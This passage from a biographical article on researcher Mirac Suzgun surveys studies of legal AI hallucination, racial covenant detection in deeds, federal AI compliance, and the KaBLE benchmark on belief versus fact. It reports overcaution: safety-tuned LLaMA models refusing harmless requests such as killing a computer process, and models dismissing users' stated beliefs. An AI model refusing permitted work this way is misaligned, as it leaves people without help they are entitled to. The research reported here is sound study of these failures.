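The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practice guides and checklists. It left out Westlaw's main AI tool. Critics said it was unfair to compare Ask Practical Law AI with Lexis+ AI, a general research tool. Emily Colbert, who ran the Thomson Reuters product, wrote in the company's *AI on Trial* that it was never meant for research into cases and statutes and that the company had designed it to decline many such questions.

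Ho replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Colbert wrote that the company gave access in the days before publication, while the researchers say it did so afterwards, but by both accounts it came too late for the first version.

Colbert's objection explains the many refusals but not the wrong answers. One wrong answer, from Ask Practical Law AI, presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The tool cited three of its own guides. All three discussed the change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

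The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May. Thomson Reuters had recommended this tool, but it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI and more often than the product the company had called unsuitable. A Geek Law Blog writer who had criticised the first version of the study called the new one "rigorous and insightful" in *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*.

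Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a Thomson Reuters post that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the researchers had asked types of questions that Westlaw rarely or never received. Magesh and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that their questions were deliberately hard and could not be used to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the companies knew what customers typically asked. The researchers wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, as the companies claimed.

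Strict grading of incomplete answers can explain only part of the gap between 42% and 90%. If the researchers had counted every incomplete answer as accurate, Westlaw would still have reached only 67%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of questions or from what each side counted as an error, but Dahn's post did not include the questions or the graded answers.

LexisNexis objected mainly to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that they had taken "a wider position" than the company, that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that it had upgraded the product since the tests. He said the promise of hallucination-free linked citations meant that users could follow each link to check the source. Magesh and colleagues thought that standard far too weak, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*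 in every answer would meet it. The company also used the results in its marketing, claiming in a post headed *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product did so at more than three times the rate of its rival's.

The rates in both studies are now weak evidence of how often current versions of the models and products go wrong. *Large Legal Fictions* tested models from 2023, and the products in *Hallucination-Free?* were already changing while the researchers were testing them. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* still repeated the figures in April 2026.

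Ho has since been studying AI in court filings. According to a November 2026 summary of this work on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI use. The HAI website also hosts *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own account of the product tests.

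### Finding racial covenants

Suzgun had a larger part in a project that used a language model to carry out a legal reform. For much of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. One 1940 deed in Santa Clara County barred anyone who wasn't white from living on the property, except as a servant. The Supreme Court made such clauses unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but they stayed in the records. In 2021, California ordered its 58 counties to find and redact the clauses. Santa Clara County had 24 million documents to search, some handwritten.

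*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2025) describes the system that RegLab built with the county's Clerk-Recorder. Surani and Suzgun were equal first authors, with four others, including Ho. Software turns each scanned page into text, and a language model flags any racial covenant in it. The researchers fine-tuned this model, an open one from the French company Mistral, on labelled deeds. The system highlights the clause, extracts the property's address and sends both to the county.

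Keyword searches were inadequate because a word like "white" may be a surname or a street name, and old scans produce garbled text. These searches had a false positive rate of 28.9%. On a test set of real deeds, the fine-tuned model produced no false positives (a precision of 1.0) and found 99% of the covenants (a recall of 0.99). It also caught some oddly worded clauses that human reviewers had missed.

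Surani and colleagues compared the cost of searching 5.2 million pages from 1907 to 1978:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One member of staff | 9.89 years | $1,400,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.63 days | $47,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.63 days | $13,634 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral model | 6 days | $258 |

The estimate of 9.89 years for manual review holds only if one person works without stopping. The researchers put the saving at 86,500 hours, which would take more than 40 years at 40 hours a week. The $258 is the cost of running the finished model, not of building the system, which took a partnership of several years.

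The county made the model the first step of its redaction process. County lawyers review each clause before it is redacted, and the unredacted originals go into a historical registry because state law requires counties to keep them. The researchers also released the model for other jurisdictions to use.

After mapping the covenants, they estimated that one in four properties in the county was subject to one by 1950, and found that ten developers appeared to be responsible for nearly a third of the covenants. The city of San Jose had owned land with burial plots reserved for white people. Historians have usually described covenants as a private substitute for official segregation, and the city's involvement complicates that account.

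### Federal AI policy

Suzgun's work on AI governance includes the white paper *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025), published on 17 January 2025 by HAI, RegLab and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. He co-led the project with Jennifer Wang, a computer science student at Brown University, and was second of six authors. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues examined how well federal agencies had carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2024 memo from the White House budget office. They looked at whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published compliance plans.

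The results were uneven. FedScoop, which covers government technology, quoted Wang and colleagues' finding that "limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates" still held back AI governance. They argued that a government-wide approach needed leadership from senior officials. According to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, the new administration rescinded the order on 20 January. This was three days after the paper came out, too soon for agencies to have acted on its advice.

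## Belief and knowledge in language models, recent work and present position

James Zou, Suzgun's other doctoral adviser, is an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford's medical school. Federico Bianchi, Suzgun, Zou and four others released *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* in September 2023. At the time, developers were fine-tuning Meta's open LLaMA models to follow instructions, often on data that focused on helpfulness and included very little about safety. Bianchi and colleagues added examples of safe replies to dangerous requests. A few hundred of these, about 3% of the training set, made the models much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

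Suzgun's best-known study with Zou also examines how language models misapply a useful behavior, in this case correcting people's mistakes.

### The KaBLE benchmark

If a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. The claim is false, but the question is about the user's belief, which they have just stated. GPT-4o answered that this could not be determined unless the user had clearly stated the belief.

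The example comes from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a preprint on which Suzgun was first and corresponding author. His co-authors were Tayfun Gur of Duke University and, at Stanford, Bianchi, Ho, Jurafsky, Zou and the philosopher Thomas Icard. Other researchers had been debating whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks. Suzgun and his co-authors found much of that work hard to assess because nobody had settled whether models understood simple sentences containing "believe" and "know".

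They built a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) to test this. They collected 50 true statements in each of ten subject areas from reference works and websites such as Britannica and the Mayo Clinic, then altered each one slightly to make it false. For example, they changed the country where QR codes were invented in 1994 from Japan to the UK. Two of the researchers independently checked that the altered statements were false.

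This gave 1,000 sentences, which the researchers put through 13 question templates to make 13,000 questions. In the table, *p* stands for the sentence:

| Task | Question | Accepted answer if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fact check | Is it true that *p*? | No, or undeterminable |
| Assertion | *p*. Is it true that *p*? | None set |
| Claim to knowledge | I know that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | None set |
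| Fact check of a belief | I believe that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | No, or undeterminable |
| First-person belief | I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*? | Yes |
| Second-guessing | I believe that *p*. Do I really believe that *p*? | Yes, or undeterminable |
| Third-person belief (two tasks, James and Mary) | James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*? | Yes |
| Belief with a distraction (two tasks) | James believes that *p*, but Mary does not. Does James? | Yes |
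| Knowledge about knowledge (three tasks) | James knows that Mary knows that *p*. Is *p* true? Does Mary know it? Does James? | None set |

If *p* is true, "yes" is always an accepted answer. Some tasks have no set answer when *p* is false, because knowledge requires truth. For example, nobody can know that QR codes were invented in the UK, so a question that begins by claiming this knowledge has no clearly correct reply.

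Suzgun and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They gave no solved examples and turned off random variation in the output. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | *p* true | *p* false |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fact check | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| Fact check of a belief | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| First-person belief | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| Second-guessing | 88.6 | 44.7 |
| Third-person belief, James | 95.6 | 80.6 |
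| Third-person belief, Mary | 95.3 | 80.9 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and GPT-4's fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-3.5 scored 51.0% on the false beliefs, more than twice GPT-4's score.

In one altered sentence, the Chinese government lends dragons to zoos. When a user said they believed this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that dragons do not exist and that the user's question showed they did not believe it. When the prompt said that James believed it, the model explained that the truth of the claim was irrelevant and answered that yes, he believed it.

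A model can also reject a true belief because its information is out of date. GPT-4o, for example, had no record of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, so it rejected a user's belief that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won it.

Suzgun and colleagues suggested that training data emphasising factual accuracy might have caused the bias. Another result fits this explanation. Adding the sentence about Mary's disbelief raised average accuracy on false beliefs by 11.7 points, excluding one model that did badly, even though it should have made the questions about James harder. The researchers thought that repeating the word "believe" might have made the task clearer.

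They also concluded that models lack a robust grasp of the link between knowledge and truth. The evidence for this is more mixed. Models were more hesitant to reject a false statement when it followed "I know", as if the phrase were evidence that it was true. The models seldom answered "undeterminable" in such cases (6% of the time for GPT-4o), and the researchers suggested that this might have been more appropriate. But "no" seems at least as good an answer to someone who claims to know something false. The nested questions are a clearer test when *p* is true, because if James knows that Mary knows *p*, then *p* must be true. GPT-4o drew that conclusion 95.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 35.8%.

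### Newer models and the published paper

A larger version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025). It covered 24 models, including some designed to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The GPT-4o figures are the same as in the preprint. DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on true first-person beliefs but 14.4% on false ones.

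The researchers compared models released before GPT-4o, in May 2024, with GPT-4o and its successors. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the paper, gives these averages:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
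| Drop when a first-person belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third-person belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had become much better at recognising falsehoods and rarely made mistakes about James's and Mary's false beliefs. They could evidently separate a belief from the facts when it was someone else's, but they had hardly improved at doing so with the user's own beliefs.

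In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, an interview about the study, Zou said he was surprised that reasoning models still had this problem. He wants models to acknowledge false beliefs because an adviser needs to know what a person thinks to give advice that suits them. He also saw a danger in this remedy, because a model that builds a picture of its user may fall back on stereotypes.

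Suzgun has expressed his views mainly in writing with his co-authors. On his web page about the preprint, they call the dragon example harmless and entertaining, but warn that the same behaviour in therapy, counselling or education could amount to "the total erasure of a person's subjective experience". Suzgun had already done some research on mental health. For *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language* (Swanson, Hsu and Suzgun, 2022), he helped develop a method that searches Reddit posts for the phrases that best explain why a trained classifier detects stress in them.

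The team wanted improvements before developers deployed models widely in critical fields. A public leaderboard for KaBLE, written in the researchers' name, includes more specific requests to developers: training aimed at reasoning about belief and knowledge, better tests of that reasoning, and safeguards in applications where mistakes could do harm. It also includes a call for research into model designs that better represent other people's perspectives.

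### Can the models not do it, or do they misread the question?

The three outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...* all welcomed the paper, and none criticised its method. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School proposed that models first register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, check it. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia thought that fact-checking by default made models less safe and less empathetic in therapy and legal advice.

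In February 2026, the same journal published a letter on a different problem of attribution. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that scholars who write with AI risk crediting ideas to the wrong people and must answer for every claim themselves. Their letter is closer to Suzgun's work on invented references than to KaBLE.

KaBLE has two weaknesses. People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, and someone who does may want to know whether the belief is true. A model trained to be helpful could reasonably take the question that way. The only accepted answer to the first-person and third-person belief questions is "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100% on them. A tendency to agree can't explain the low scores on false first-person beliefs, but it may have inflated some of the high scores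 on the beliefs of James and Mary.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) examined whether models might be misreading the question in KaBLE's first-person belief task. They gave the task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions in turn. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. The reversal makes sense if the models were checking facts, because a model that does so will be less likely to accept that a user doubts something true.

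When a user stated a belief with 0% to 80% confidence, the five largest models nearly always acknowledged it, whether or not it was true. At 100% confidence, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

Nguyen and Salim then had another model classify a sample of the written reasoning. In 43% of cases, the reasoning was mainly a fact check. When the claim was false, answers with this kind of reasoning were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. DeepSeek R1's very low score in the 2025 paper may have a similar cause. Step-by-step reasoning helps on tasks like those in BIG-Bench Hard, but here it can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked.

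To find out whether fact-checking was causing the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. These are the percentages of correct answers on false claims, averaged over the ten models:

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
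| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion", meaning that the models can report a belief but tend to answer whether it is true. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt removed much of the error, which suggests that the models have some grasp of the difference between belief and fact. But the instruction may also have made them more likely to say yes to any question. Testing questions whose correct answer is "no" would settle this, but Nguyen and Salim leave that for future work.

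They also tried altering the models' attention, the internal mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier parts of the text as it writes each word. They weakened the attention from the answer to the disputed claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in fact-checking the same claims fell only from 83% to 80%. In the other nine models, the effects were small, mixed or absent.

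The title of the 2025 paper still fairly describes how the models behaved. The paper suggested that training had biased them towards factual accuracy, and this explanation now looks better supported than the idea that they lack the concept of belief. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. They also point out that someone could use an instruction against fact-checking to stop a model from correcting real misinformation.

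### Notes between problems

In meta-prompting, Suzgun and Kalai had given each "expert" a clean slate so that it would not repeat earlier mistakes. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026), which Suzgun wrote with Mert Yuksekgonul, Bianchi, Jurafsky and Zou, is about the drawback of a clean slate. A model that treats each problem separately has to rediscover the same solution every time. The method gives it a set of notes to keep and revise:

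```
notes = empty
for each problem:
    answer = model(problem, notes)
    notes  = model(notes, problem, answer)
```

In the last step, the model selects what to keep from its latest attempt and rewrites the notes. It stores short strategies and pieces of code rather than whole transcripts, which keeps the prompt from growing too long. The method does not give the model the right answers or change its parameters, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

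The Game of 24 shows why this can help so much. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 combinations of operations and five ways of placing the brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions to try. Language models are bad at this kind of search, but a short Python program can do it almost instantly. GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without notes. Its success rate rose to 99% after it found a solution in Python and saved it, because it could then use the same code on every new set of numbers instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

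GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved similarly at balancing equations, from around 50% to nearly perfect accuracy. Claude's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, more than doubled once it kept algebraic insights from earlier questions. The gains were smaller on broad tests of knowledge, where the questions are less related. They were 9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8% on engineering and physics problems in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Because the model judges its own work, a mistake in its notes could spread to later answers.

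*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which Zou co-wrote with another group, builds directly on this method. A model that rewrites all its notes at once may shorten them too much and lose useful details. Zou and his co-authors therefore had the model reflect on what went right or wrong in a separate step, then add and edit individual entries.

Suzgun and Zou also worked on *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by the expected cost of one correct answer, calculated as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs two cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs four cents.

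### Position in late 2026

Stanford Law School's *Class of 2026 Graduation* (2026), the programme for the ceremony on 13 June 2026, lists Suzgun among the JD graduates. He received a Pro Bono Distinction, which the school gives for at least 50 hours of unpaid legal work. In 2024–25, he was co-president of two student societies, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Law Society and the Stanford Law and Technology Association.

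In August 2026, his Stanford RegLab profile still described him as a JD candidate, a PhD student and a graduate student fellow. He was no longer a JD candidate by then, so the profile is weak evidence that he still held the other two positions. He is probably still working on his doctorate. As far as is publicly known, he had not completed it or taken up a clerkship or other new post by early December 2026.
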